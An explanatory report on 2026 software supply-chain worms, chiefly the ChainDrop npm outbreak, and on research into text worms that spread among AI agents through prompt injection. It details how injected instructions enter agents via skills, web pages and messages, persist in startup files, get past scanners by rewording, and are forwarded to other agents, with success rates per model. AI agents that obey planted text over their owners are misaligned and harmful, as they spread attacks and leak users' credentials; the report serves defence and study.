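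The objection is strongest against a long, strict cooldown that nobody monitors, especially when combined with pnpm's evidence rule. A project using both, with a seven-day wait, would have blocked uuid 13.0.1 on 29 April because its evidence was missing. It would then have blocked the replacement until 11 May because it was too new, delaying the fix by 12 days. The objection is much weaker against a three-day default that exempts known security fixes. Most malicious releases disappear within hours, so there is little reason to wait longer.

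### What if everyone waits?

Another worry is that cooldowns work only because other people don't use them. On this view, someone has to install the malware first and notice a problem, so if everyone waited a day, the outbreak would start 24 hours later.

Santos-Grueiro's replay can't settle this, because it assumes the registry would have removed each release exactly when it did. Most people were not waiting to install new releases at the time, and early victims helped with some of the removals, including those of eslint-scope, Ultralytics and LiteLLM.

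But security companies can find malware without waiting for victims, by downloading new releases and scanning the code themselves. Endor Labs flagged SANDWORM_MODE's packages within five minutes, and StepSecurity's scanner detected the malicious TanStack releases. Elastic runs a similar monitor and published the first alerts it raised for ChainDrop. If everybody waited three days before installing new releases, scanners would have that long to find malware they now often find in minutes. They would miss some malware that a victim would have caught, but victims have usually lost their passwords by the time they raise the alarm.

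A universal cooldown would also lead attackers to put more effort into code that scanners can't recognise and less into spreading quickly. SANDWORM_MODE's built-in delay was an early attempt to outlast automated tests, but it didn't hide the worm from Endor Labs, which examined the code instead of waiting for it to activate.

For now, the situation is hypothetical because npm users don't wait unless they choose to, and Dependabot doesn't delay security updates. Waiting times also differ, from one day in pnpm to three in Dependabot and seven in many projects' own settings. If scanners miss a malicious release, the people with the shortest wait will install it first, and everyone with a longer one will have at least two more days to hear about it.

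## August to December 2026: ChainDrop and the worms that followed

On 4 August 2026, four weeks after npm 12 came out, an attacker hijacked the GitHub account behind keyv, a JavaScript library for storing data, and used the project's release workflow to publish a version containing a worm. StepSecurity, which named the worm ChainDrop, counted 2,212 malicious versions of 444 packages in under four hours. The attacker released 11 of the packages, and the worm apparently published the rest with its victims' tokens. Other totals are higher. Aikido counted over 1,300 packages, according to TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*.

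### A release prepared in half an hour

keyv used trusted publishing, so the attacker didn't need an npm token. According to Likhith, they did everything through the maintainer's GitHub account. It is unclear how they got into it, though Microsoft thinks they had stolen the maintainer's credentials.

At 09:02 UTC the attacker added a change that looked like routine preparation for version 6.0.0. It raised the version number in 26 other files, as a real release would. It also added the malware, a pre-install script to run it, and a test confirming that the script was there. The test might have led someone skimming the change to take the script for a planned feature. The attacker deleted the test 21 minutes later, before the release.

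Another edit made the new version the default. npm labels one version of each package as the latest and installs it unless the user specifies another. keyv's maintainer kept the setting for this label outside the repository, where it still pointed to the 5.x series. The attacker rewrote the release script to prefer a value inside the repository, so 6.0.0 became the latest version as soon as the workflow published it at 09:35.

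keyv's provenance attestation was genuine, as TanStack's had been in May. But keyv's malware was in the source code rather than in a tampered cache, so an independent rebuild would have produced the same malicious package.

Likhith recommends requiring a second person to approve every change, even the owner's. That could have stopped this attacker, but many packages have only one active maintainer. Staged publishing would suit those packages better. It requires an npm second factor to approve a release, which the attacker doesn't seem to have had.

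Nine packages from a related project, cacheable, followed between 10:09 and 10:14, and the last of the 11 came out at 10:28. They included flat-cache and file-entry-cache, which each have almost 150 million downloads a week, while keyv has about 154 million.

Those figures overstate how many people were at risk, because they cover every version of a package. npm's default rule doesn't move a project from keyv 5 to keyv 6, so the malicious release mainly reached people who asked for the latest version or whose dependencies set no upper version limit. The malicious versions of flat-cache and file-entry-cache were small updates, which the default rule accepts only for projects already using the newest series.

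Security companies noticed the attack almost at once. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) reports that the company's monitor raised an alert at around 5:39 a.m. Eastern time. If that means daylight time, the alert came at 09:39 UTC, four minutes after keyv 6.0.0 appeared. The first public warning came at 10:17, npm began removing packages at 10:39, and keyv 6.0.0 remained the latest version until about 11:15. Most of the exposure therefore came after scanners had found the malware. At 18:10 the latest version of an AI toolkit from Picsart, a photo-editing company, was still infected.

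### From 11 packages to 444

The first infected package from another publisher was a document viewer, which appeared at 09:38, three minutes after keyv 6.0.0. By 13:20, 433 packages from other publishers were infected. The worm used much the same infection method as Shai-Hulud, and it left the original code unchanged, so the packages still worked.

Likhith argues that only automatic spread can explain why a dozen unrelated organisations published the same malware within a few hours, using their own credentials. But an attacker with a stock of stolen tokens could also have done this with a script, as CanisterWorm's operators did in March. A worm is still the better explanation for most of the outbreak, because ChainDrop's payload contains everything it needed to publish by itself. However, three minutes is very quick, and the attacker may have started some of the second wave with tokens stolen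 earlier.

Five groups, @servicetitan, @onereach, @or-sdk, @ornikar and @qlik, account for 363 of the 433 infected packages, so the worm grew mainly by reaching a few companies that each had many packages. Most of the packages were parts of companies' design systems and developer kits, which probably have far fewer users than keyv. An outbreak that moves from widely used packages to little-used ones should slow down by itself, though npm was also removing infected packages by then.

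The worm published about five malicious versions of each package in the second wave, probably because several copies of it infected the same packages repeatedly, as may have happened in September 2025. Unit 42 saw one package receive a second malicious version after six minutes and another 70 minutes later. Likhith thinks the worm republished the packages' old versions, but Microsoft and Unit 42 (2026) both found that the code takes the latest version and raises the last part of its number.

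It is hard to estimate how many machines ran ChainDrop. Unit 42 detected it in ten environments, but could detect it only where its own products were running. It also found 453 public GitHub repositories with the worm's label, in five accounts. The oldest dated from 11 May, the day of the TanStack attack, so some probably belong to earlier outbreaks. ChainDrop also created these repositories only when it couldn't reach its main server. Counting repositories is therefore a poor way to measure its spread, though it was a reasonable one for the 2025 worms.

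StepSecurity instead searched about 44,000 public build runs from an eight-hour period for connections to the attackers' server and found 15. Five were its own tests, and the other ten came from Backstage, an open-source tool for building developer websites. That is a low rate, but the search covered only projects that used StepSecurity's monitoring, and those projects are probably more careful than most.

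### Why npm 12 did not prevent the outbreak

npm 12 would have protected most of the people who used it, because ChainDrop's packages relied on a pre-install script. Both Microsoft and Elastic advised users to upgrade. But the new version had been available for only 28 days, and Node.js still came with npm 11.

A one-day cooldown on new releases would have protected even people with older software from nearly all the malicious versions, which were only minutes or hours old when people installed them. npm offered a cooldown but left it off by default. The Next Web's *A worm tore through npm by making the malware look perfectly legitimate* concludes that two simple measures, blocking install scripts and waiting a few days, would have stopped most of the attack.

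The worm also depended on a type of npm token that GitHub was trying to phase out. Elastic found that the worm used a stolen token only if the token could publish packages without a second factor. npm had cancelled all such tokens on 19 May, so any that ChainDrop used must have been created by maintainers in the 11 weeks since.

Likhith suggests that ChainDrop could create its own npm tokens that skip the second authentication factor. Elastic and Microsoft describe code that only checks whether a token can skip it. Their account fits the timing better, because npm had stopped letting these tokens create others a few days earlier.

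A lock file isn't always enough to keep a worm out. Backstage had one, which the worm never changed, but one of the project's tests deliberately ignores it. The test creates a new application and installs the latest versions of its dependencies, to check that the process works for new users. Between 09:31 and 10:40, it repeatedly installed an infected package, most likely keyv. StepSecurity found no evidence of stolen credentials, and the test's only token was a temporary one that expired with the job. A cooldown on that test would have kept the worm out, but the test would no longer have checked the newest packages.

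### Settings files that start the worm

Like the May worm, ChainDrop could also use VS Code and Claude Code settings to reach people who never installed an infected package. In VS Code it used a task, a job, such as compiling code, that can start when someone opens the project's folder. In Claude Code it used a hook, a command that runs at a set moment, such as the start of a session. Developers store both kinds of settings with the project's code, so anyone who downloads the project gets them too.

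When the worm found a suitable GitHub token, it added a malicious task and a malicious hook to the repositories the token could change. It also added the payload and two copies of a loader, a small program that starts the payload. It made these changes under Claude's name, so they looked like a coding assistant's work. Elastic found that, with one type of GitHub token, the worm would alter up to 50 branches (parallel versions) of each repository. A maintainer who cleaned only the main branch could leave infected copies in the others.

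Unit 42 tested both routes and found that only the VS Code one starts the worm. When a developer opens an infected project in VS Code, the task runs the loader in Claude Code's folder. That loader finds the payload in the same folder and starts the worm. If the developer starts Claude Code instead, the hook runs the other loader, in VS Code's folder. Nothing more happens because the worm never put a payload there.

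Elastic instead says that each program runs the loader in its own folder. In that case, Claude Code would start the worm but VS Code would not. But the settings Likhith copied from keyv's repository match Unit 42's description, so Elastic probably mixed up the two folders.

The VS Code route relied on automatic tasks, which Microsoft turned off by default in January 2026 after months of attacks that used them, according to OpenSourceMalware's *npm v12* (2026). If Priya had a current copy of VS Code with its default settings, neither route would have started this version of the worm. However, many developers have turned automatic tasks back on, and some other tools do it for them, so North Korean attackers still use malicious tasks.

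OpenSourceMalware expects something similar with npm 12, because developers with deadlines will approve whatever their project needs. npm's default may remain somewhat more effective, since a developer can approve one package without turning off the protection for all the others.

There is little evidence that ChainDrop infected many people through these settings. Unit 42 describes one infection that started inside VS Code, but the payload ran from the folder of the installed cacheable package, so it looks like an ordinary installation rather than a planted task. But the attackers could easily fix the Claude Code route by putting a second copy of the payload in VS Code's folder. A cooldown wouldn't help against either route, because no package manager is involved.

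ChainDrop also stole saved logins for AI coding tools, whereas SANDWORM_MODE had looked for keys to AI services. Likhith found that ChainDrop searched for files belonging to Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Gemini, OpenClaw and several other tools. A thief with one of these logins may be able to use the victim's subscription, even if the victim has never created a key.

### A server address on a public blockchain

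Malware often contains the address of the server that receives the stolen data, so defenders can block that address or get the server shut down. ChainDrop instead looked up the address in a smart contract, a small program stored on the Ethereum blockchain. GlassWorm had used the Solana blockchain for its instructions, and CanisterWorm had used the Internet Computer.

To read the contract, the worm contacted one of the public gateways that let ordinary programs use Ethereum. If that gateway didn't answer, the worm tried another. Unit 42 counted roughly 60 gateways in the code, and Likhith counted 75. The contract returned a list of web domains, and the worm encrypted the stolen data and sent it to one of them. Only the contract's owner could change the list, using a single transaction. Every copy of the worm would then find the new address.

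During the outbreak, Unit 42 saw the attackers add a new domain, registered at 15:15 UTC on 4 August. It observed the first connection to that domain less than an hour later, and over about the next 19 hours it saw related traffic involving victims on four continents. A company that had blocked only the first domain that morning would no longer have been protected by the evening.

CanisterWorm's canister became unavailable after two days because of a policy violation. Ethereum has no central operator to enforce such a policy, so ChainDrop's contract will probably remain there. Defenders also cannot easily block the gateways, because legitimate programs need them. For this reason, StepSecurity decided not to block them for its customers.

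A public blockchain also has disadvantages for attackers. Anyone can read the contract's current list, as the worm does, so defenders can learn about a new domain as soon as the attackers add it. The contract doesn't send alerts when the list changes, so defenders have to keep checking it.

The blockchain also records the attackers' preparations. Unit 42 found that they registered three domains within eight seconds of one another on 22 May and created the contract three days later. They therefore had the system ready about ten weeks before they attacked keyv. They funded the system through a cryptocurrency exchange and later sent some of the money to an address at Binance, another exchange. Unit 42 considers that address the best lead to the operator's identity.

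Unit 42 doesn't attribute ChainDrop to TeamPCP, because the Shai-Hulud code it builds on had been public since May. The worm stops if a computer uses Russian, which Likhith takes as a sign of Russian-speaking operators. This is weak evidence, since anybody could add such a check to avoid trouble with the Russian authorities or to mislead investigators.

The attackers' server could also send back code for the worm to run, so the attackers could tailor the code to each victim. Unit 42 tested the server with dummy data and received an empty reply. The attackers may have left this feature off or reserved it for victims who interested them.

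Blocking the server did not cut ChainDrop off completely. If the worm couldn't read the contract, it searched public GitHub records for a replacement address signed with the attackers' key, though Unit 42 found that the attackers had not yet published one. If it still couldn't deliver the data, it could put the encrypted files in a public repository under the victim's account.

In some cases the worm also published a stolen GitHub token in the message attached to a code change, with a warning that revoking the token would crash live servers. Elastic thought the warning was meant to scare developers out of revoking it. Unit 42 found that other copies of the worm searched for the warning text to find tokens they could use, as Shai-Hulud 2.0 had done with its public repositories. Defenders could also search for the text and revoke any tokens they found.

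Likhith recommends that build runners connect only to approved addresses. Such a rule would usually have blocked the Ethereum gateways and the attackers' server, leaving ChainDrop with only its GitHub channels. Likhith says it would have stopped the worm at its first step, downloading Bun, but that is probably too optimistic, because Bun came from GitHub, which many builds have to reach, and some machines already had it. StepSecurity sells a product that enforces such rules.

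### A routine for one OpenSearch project

ChainDrop had a separate way to infect the JavaScript library for OpenSearch, a popular search engine. Before stealing anything, the worm checked whether it was running in that library's GitHub repository. In one particular workflow there, it would use the workflow's identity token to get a publishing credential from npm and release a malicious version of the library. In any other workflow, it would stop without stealing anything. Unit 42 thinks it was designed to stop so that it wouldn't be noticed where a maintainer was most likely to look.

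The worm would have added one line to this version of the package, not a malicious install script. The line would have named an optional dependency that sounded like part of OpenSearch. The dependency pointed to a specific change in the project's own GitHub repository, so a reviewer could easily have mistaken it for an internal tool. The release would also have carried a genuine provenance attestation.

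Unit 42 did not see the worm use this routine, and it could not have run anywhere else. Whoever adapted the May worm into ChainDrop may have left the routine in. OpenSearch was among the May worm's victims, and Semgrep had found that on build runners that worm also added a dependency leading to the attackers' code. The attackers may instead have planned a new attack, but they would still have needed to get the worm into that workflow.

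A scanner that looks only for suspicious install scripts could miss a package like this, but npm 12, which blocks dependencies from Git repositories, would probably have stopped it.

### Smaller outbreaks after August

None of the later incidents in the table is known to have come close to ChainDrop's size. The table omits CrowdStrike's July report on a worm whose activity resembled that of AI agents, because the report was about SANDWORM_MODE, from February. For several entries, researchers found worm code in a package, which doesn't prove that the worm spread to others.

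| Date in 2026 | Packages | Known reach | How the attack moved on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 August | keyv and related packages | 11 packages | Operator |
| 4 August | ChainDrop's second wave | 433 packages by 13:20 UTC | Mostly self-spreading |
| September | Packages found by Aikido | Four npm releases | Contained worm code |
| September | MemTensor | Packages on npm and PyPI | Contained worm code |
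| October | Tensorlake | Its official npm package | Contained worm code |
| November | A malicious Ruby package | One package | Contained worm code |
| 17 November | Microsoft's agent-framework | Two PyPI releases | Operator |

The four releases in early September contained a version of Shai-Hulud that researchers had already documented. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that it reappeared after 111 days, which puts its previous appearance at about 19 May, the day of the AntV wave. The gap must refer to this particular malware, since ChainDrop struck during it. More worryingly, the worm got past npm's malware scanning even though it was already known.

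The worm in packages from MemTensor, which makes memory software for AI models, started when someone ran a package's code, so it did not need an install script. npm 12's new default therefore did not protect a developer who installed one of these packages and then used it.

In October the worm appeared in the official npm package of Tensorlake, which sells computing services for AI applications. Antipov (2026), in *Shai-Hulud прошёл через парадный вход. Официальный Tensorlake стал червём*, describes it as entering through the front door. The infected package was the real one, so checking for misspelt names would not have helped. Like the May worm, the October worm could destroy files if the victim revoked a stolen key.

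A month later, a descendant of Shai-Hulud appeared in a Ruby package, where npm's new defaults have no effect. It ran during installation, stole credentials and tampered with AI coding tools, according to *Shai-Hulud Descendant Surfaces in Malicious Ruby Gem That Steals Credentials* (Pandya, 2026). ChainDrop had already collected credentials for RubyGems, the Ruby registry, in August, although it published only to npm. There is no evidence that anyone used those credentials to publish the November package, but an attacker could easily use them to spread further.

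On 17 November, attackers published two malicious releases of agent-framework, Microsoft's Python library for building AI agents. Wiz's Benjamin Read (2026), in *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised*, dates the first to 20:35 UTC and the second to 33 minutes later. Both included a Python startup file like the one in LiteLLM 1.82.8. The malware stole credentials, mainly for Microsoft's Azure cloud, but it was not a worm because it did not publish anything.

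The releases probably came from outside the project's normal process. The first had no matching release on GitHub, lacked one of the two files that Microsoft normally publishes, and came out without the companion package that is usually released with it. Read had not confirmed how the attacker got in. Someone had stolen the PyPI token for another Microsoft package, durabletask, earlier in the year, but Wiz had found no link between the two attacks.

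The second release could also request identity tokens from GitHub Actions and exchange them for access to Azure if the victim had set up the two services to trust each other. Companies do this to avoid storing cloud passwords on build runners, but malware already inside the workflow can abuse it, just as it can abuse trusted publishing.

Elastic detected the attack six minutes after the first release, and both versions were gone from PyPI by about 21:30. At the library's usual rate of 41,000 downloads a week, people would have downloaded it about 220 times while the malicious versions were available. The attackers used a free online service to receive the data, and Wiz confirmed that it captured at most 50 requests. One infected machine could send several requests, because the malware ran each time Python started, so the attackers probably received data from fewer than 50 victims.

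## Laboratory worms that spread through AI agents' instructions, 2024 to 2026

ChainDrop and related worms are programs that copy their own code. Researchers have also built worms from ordinary text, which spread because AI agents follow instructions in what they read.

Suppose a company runs several agents in a shared chat channel, and an attacker posts a message there asking agents to add a few lines to their startup notes. If one agent does, its software loads those lines at the start of every session, and the agent treats them as standing orders from its owner. One of the lines is an instruction to pass the whole text to any agent it meets. If the next agent also obeys, the cycle repeats without the attacker needing a stolen password or a software bug.

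This is possible because a language model receives its owner's instructions, its own notes and strangers' messages as one stream of text. Developers can train a model to give some parts more weight than others, but the model still can't reliably tell a real instruction from a message that imitates one.

Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated such a worm in 2024 with Morris II, named after the Morris worm of 1988. It targeted email assistants that search old messages for relevant ones and add them to the model's prompt before drafting a reply. A malicious email among those messages could make the model copy the email's text into its reply. The reply then joined the recipient's stored messages, where another assistant could retrieve it. Morris II never took control of the assistant, and it stopped spreading once the assistant no longer retrieved the malicious email.

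### AgentWorm and OpenClaw

In March 2026, *AgentWorm* described a text worm that could survive a restart. It targeted OpenClaw, an open-source program for running a personal AI agent, with more than 40,000 active installations. OpenClaw agents can run commands, edit files and talk on over 50 messaging services. They keep their standing instructions in text files, which OpenClaw loads into every new session without checking who wrote them.

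The worm adds its payload to the startup steps in one of these files, so the agent runs it at the beginning of each session. It also adds a rule to the same file that makes the agent send the worm's text to others during ordinary conversations.

The researchers tested three routes into an agent: a web page, a direct message and a skill. A skill is a bundle of instructions, sometimes with scripts, for doing a task. OpenClaw users get skills from a public marketplace called ClawHub. The researchers ran each combination of the three routes, three payloads and five models 50 times, for 2,250 trials in all. They counted a trial as a success only if the agent saved the worm's text, ran the payload after a restart and then included the text in a later reply.

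| Model | Web page | Skill | Direct message | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All models | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

Skills were the most effective route for every model except MiniMax. Most attacks through web pages and messages failed against GLM-5, but nine in ten through skills succeeded, perhaps because agents normally follow a new skill's setup steps.

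Agents that refused the worm at first sometimes complied on a later attempt. The worm could try each agent up to three times, and repeated attempts raised its success rate from 54% to 78% against DeepSeek and from 22% to 40% against Kimi. No agent removed the text once it was in the file, and it was still there after five restarts in all 90 trials where this was checked.

The researchers also tested the worm on chains of up to five agents. It travelled an average of 4.8 steps through skills and 4.1 through web pages, both of which gave every agent an identical copy. It averaged only 3.0 steps through direct messages, because each model reworded the text and gradually made it vaguer. The persistence and chain tests apparently used only MiniMax, the study's default model and the easiest of the five models to infect, so the others would probably have broken the chains sooner.

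The attack also worked on Hermes Agent, a separately developed program that scans skills before installing them. The scanner blocked the original malicious skills every time, but reworded versions passed. The reworded skills succeeded in 57% of 60 trials with MiniMax, compared with 91% for skills on OpenClaw.

### Stopping the payload without stopping the worm

Some OpenClaw users try to protect their agents with written warnings. The researchers took three sets of warnings from public guides and templates and tested them on four of the models. Without warnings, the worm succeeded in 65% of trials. General advice to be careful reduced this to 55%, and telling the agent to treat outside content as data reduced it to 53%. Forbidding the agent to change its own instruction files at a stranger's request cut it to 37%.

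The strongest warning often failed because the agent read it in the same file as the worm's text, gave the two equal weight and followed the more detailed one. The worm's success rate through skills unexpectedly rose from 65% with the first set of warnings to 75% with the second. The researchers suggest a reason, but each figure comes from only 60 trials, so the rise could easily be chance.

Restrictions outside the model worked better, though one of them could leave owners unaware that their agents were infecting others. When the researchers limited which commands an agent could run, the payload failed every time, but the worm still got into the instruction file in 75% of trials, and the agent passed it on in 70%.

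OpenClaw's sandbox reduced all three figures to zero. It runs the agent's tools in a temporary container and throws away any changes at the end of the session, so the worm's text never reaches the real instruction file.

Few people seem to use the sandbox. The researchers found 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files on GitHub, and the sandbox was off in all of them. Of the 36 that were backups of people's own setups, 29 required a login to reach the agent. This keeps strangers from connecting directly, but the worm arrives through a conversation the owner has already allowed. The sample is small, and people who publish their settings may be less careful than others.

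### Spreading between different agent programs

In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (May 2026), Zha and Wang tested whether a text worm could spread from one kind of agent program to another. They studied three open-source programs, which they did not name because the developers were still working on fixes. They first traced which stored files could reach the model and found 31 that an agent could change and later read back.

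The worm used the list of tasks that many agents check at regular intervals. After an agent saved the worm's text there, the next scheduled check fed it to the model without anyone asking. The agent then posted the text in a shared channel. Starting from a single message and without any changes, the worm infected a chain of three agents in each program and another chain that crossed between programs. In another test, an agent with few permissions passed the text to one that could run commands, which then carried out the attacker's instructions.

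These results show that such a worm is possible, but not how often it would succeed. Zha and Wang report 100% compliance from both models they tested, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but don't give the number of trials, so the figure could come from three trials or 300. Both models were fairly old by May 2026.

Zha and Wang also used language models to write worm text that would still work after other agents summarised or reworded it. The optimised text did better than the original, though they don't say by how much. The rewording that weakened *AgentWorm*'s direct messages may therefore not stop a more determined attacker.

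Another of their tests suggests a limit to the sandbox result. An agent that could not write files could not save the worm's text but could still forward it. The OpenClaw researchers checked for spreading in a new conversation, where an agent needs the saved rule, so a sandboxed agent might still repeat the text in the conversation where it first arrived.

### Blocking the return of untrusted text

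The defence that Zha and Wang propose starts from a sequence that a lasting text worm has to complete:

> untrusted text enters a file → the model later reads that file → the agent takes a risky action

Risky actions include running commands, changing permissions, saving trusted notes and sending messages to other agents. Ordinary permissions don't solve the problem because each step may be harmless alone, and an agent needs to write files, read them and send messages to do its job.

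Under the proposed rules, the software labels any file that has received untrusted text. It does not load that file into a model that can still take risky actions, although an ordinary program may process the file. Core instruction files can't change while the agent is running.

These rules don't cover untrusted text that the agent reads for the first time, such as an incoming email. The software lets the agent read the text but then blocks risky actions. The agent can still summarise the email, but it can't message another agent unless someone approves or an outside check clears the text.

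Zha and Wang prove that no worm can complete the sequence under these rules. The first rule covers untrusted text that comes back through a file, and the second covers text that arrives from outside. The proof assumes that the software detects every read and every risky action, and that labels are never lost. An agent with direct access to the computer's files could break the first assumption.

In their tests on one of the three programs, the defence blocked every attack they had demonstrated. They say normal work continued, but give no counts or measurements of delay. The defence could make an email assistant much less useful, since its rules treat replying to a stranger as risky, and that is one of the main things people want the assistant to do.

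### From setup instructions to installed packages

A skill is a kind of dependency, and coding agents install ordinary packages with similarly little scrutiny. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) asked agents to set up small Python projects by following the projects' own instructions. The request was harmless, but the researchers had altered the projects' files, and only those, for example so that a package came from an untrusted registry.

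Their July study tested nine combinations of a model and a harness, the program that lets the model run commands. The table gives the number of runs, out of ten, in which the agent avoided or reported the untrusted source before installing anything.

| Harness and model | Registry at a public web address | Registry on the same machine | Registry hidden in the dependency list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
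| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copilot CLI, Opus 4.8 | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| Copilot CLI, Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.3-codex | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Cursor, automatic choice | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agents installed the package from the untrusted public address in 60 of 90 runs. They missed the registry on the same machine in 73 runs and the hidden registry in 65. The same-machine result is the least worrying, because developers sometimes have good reasons to run a registry on their own computer.

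A better model did not guarantee a safer result. Opus caught the registry hosted on the same machine every time in Claude Code, but in only 9 of 30 runs in Copilot. The researchers attribute the difference to Claude Code's pause before it runs a command. When the model was Sonnet and the registry was at a public address, Copilot was safer, which they attribute to the security advice in its built-in prompt.

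Agents were much better at noticing wrong names. They corrected obvious misspellings in almost every run, so simple typosquatting may work less well on agents than on people. Names that differed only in punctuation were harder to catch, and Cursor installed them in 28 of 30 runs.

### Warnings that come after the installation

Agents often recognised an attack only after installing the package. In the tests with misleading names, they tried to install the wrong package 91 times and pointed out the mistake afterwards in 68 cases. In another test, Sonnet installed a malicious package in all ten runs, then identified it every time when the user casually asked for a security review.

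By then, the warning may be useless, because code that runs during installation can send passwords out before the agent has finished its report. If the code runs only when a program loads the package, there is still little time, because an agent usually loads a new package immediately to check that it works, as Bagmar and Saraf asked theirs to do.

A late warning is more useful when the package is legitimate but has a known security flaw, because the developer can still update it before anyone exploits the flaw. The agents installed such vulnerable versions in all 270 runs and mentioned the flaw afterwards in 43.

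Bagmar and Saraf wrote a small program that checks a package's name, source and version before Claude Code can install it. It caught 10 of the 11 attacks they tried it on. It missed only a package suggested by an error message, which every agent had refused to install anyway. It also wrongly flagged 5 of the 1,000 most downloaded Python packages. The results are promising, but they had designed the program with those 11 attacks in mind, and it checks only one way of installing packages.

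A package worm could use the same weakness, though none of these attacks was itself a worm. ChainDrop planted agent settings in repositories it could change, and a similar worm could edit the setup instructions instead. The next agent to set up the project might then install the malware without a person choosing the package. Bagmar and Saraf did not test this combination.

### Reviews and versions of skills and MCP servers

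ClawHub reviews skills automatically. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared the results of three scanners on 67,453 skills that were public on 31 May. Only 468 skills had warnings from all three scanners, and about 82% of the flagged skills had a warning from just one.

The marketplace uses a language model to classify skills based on this evidence. It classified 206 skills as malicious and 25,504 as suspicious, or 38% of the total. VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus programs, flagged 73% of the malicious skills. NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which looks for risky instructions and permissions, flagged only 7% of the malicious skills but 75% of the suspicious ones. A scanner like SkillSpector would be better suited to catching a text worm with no malicious code, but it flags so many skills that most users would probably learn to ignore its warnings.

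These verdicts are automated, so they don't show how many skills are actually dangerous. The researchers work for NVIDIA and the foundation behind OpenClaw, though their results are unfavorable to both organizations' tools. ClawHub had not yet introduced skill signatures, which could show whether a skill had changed since its review.

Koc and colleagues cite an audit by Koi Security that found 341 malicious skills among 2,857. The count later rose to 824 as the marketplace grew. Some of the skills stole credentials or gave attackers remote access. The malicious skills were poisoned packages in a new format, and nothing in this account suggests that they spread from one agent to another.

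The public registry of MCP servers records versions of a server's description, packages and address, but not of the tools it offers, according to Kraishan. A tool's description can therefore change without leaving a trace in the registry. SANDWORM_MODE's rogue server carried its hidden instructions in tool descriptions.

Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 41% had changed a recorded description or destination while keeping the same identifiers. At least half of the servers that changed anything first did so on the day they were published. Most of these changes were probably routine, but a user who checks a server only once may soon be relying on a different description or destination.

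Kraishan's scanner examined code from 14,353 servers and found no hidden instructions in tool descriptions. But it could recover descriptions from only 4,238 repositories, and it looked only for fairly obvious wording. It also could not have found SANDWORM_MODE's server, because the malware wrote that server directly onto victims' computers.

### Test conditions and real use

*AgentWorm* estimates how fast its worm would spread by multiplying the success rate found in experiments by an assumed five contacts per infected agent in each round. This gives an R (new infections per infected agent) of 2.0 for Kimi and 4.2 for MiniMax. At the average success rate of 63%, the worm would grow only if each infected agent reached more than 1.6 uninfected ones before somebody cleaned it. An agent that talks only to its owner may never meet another agent, while one that shares a company channel with dozens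 of others could pass that threshold in minutes.

The worm also had unusually good conditions in the experiments. All the agents ran on one computer and talked through a simulated channel with no other traffic. In a real channel, people might notice the strange request, and the messaging service might shorten or block it. The researchers expect a real worm to spread more slowly for these reasons. But they used fixed messages, which a skilled attacker could adapt to each target.

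Using a single R can also obscure an outbreak that depends on two kinds of agent. In an invented example, an infected email assistant infects an average of 0.5 other email assistants and 0.6 coding agents, and an infected coding agent infects 0.5 other coding agents and 0.6 email assistants. The worm would die out within either group alone, but it grows when the groups are connected because each infection leads to 1.1 more. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* works through a similar example, in which isolating the agents and controlling what they could save reduced the combined rate from 1.092 to 0.381. A company that tests its email assistants and coding agents separately could miss the spread between them.

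AI can also drive a traditional worm, which breaks into machines over a network. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which a language model studies each machine, plans an attack and copies the worm's software onto it. The attacker supplies this model, whereas a text worm has to manipulate the victim's. The model runs on hijacked computers, so no AI company can cut it off. In 15 week-long trials on an isolated network of 33 machines, the worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 of them. The researchers had planted at least one exploitable flaw on every machine and installed no active defences, so the trials show how well the worm handles vulnerable machines but not how easily it would find them in a real company.

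OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, found self-copying text in the company's own model training environments in June, while OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.6, according to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026). In the examples, models based on GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 obeyed the text, which spread through emails, files and Slack messages. The weakness therefore extends beyond the open models in the OpenClaw tests, although CBINEWS gives no success rates. OpenAI now includes such attacks in training and expects future models to resist them better.

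Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that OpenAI disclosed the finding on 25 September and saw no effects beyond simulated actions. The company also said it had no sign of such text in real security incidents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* found no public case up to 5 August of a more elaborate attack, in which hidden instructions lie dormant in many agents and later make them destroy data. That search was narrower, so its result is weak evidence about simpler text worms.

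None of the laboratory studies reports a text worm spreading among real users' agents. But such a worm would be harder to notice than one on npm. Anyone can scan npm's new releases, whereas agents often exchange messages in private channels that outside researchers can't see.

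## The harm so far, and how companies respond to an infection

Package worms have had victims, but their number is hard to estimate because most published figures are for infected packages rather than affected people or companies. The figures for ChainDrop, the npm worm of August 2026, differ especially widely. News reports said it had infected up to 1,300 packages with two billion monthly downloads, while Unit 42 detected the malware running in ten environments.

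### What the ChainDrop totals measure

The figure of 1,300 packages comes from a TechRadar headline that mislabeled versions as packages. The article itself quotes Aikido's count of 1,381 versions of 868 packages. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) correctly gives the total as "over 1,300 package versions".

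Even the count of 868 packages is doubtful, and the true number is probably around 450. ITPro reported that Aikido counted 444 packages across the same 1,381 versions, which matches StepSecurity's package count. Integrity360 lists only 452 packages, although it counts far more versions (2,251).

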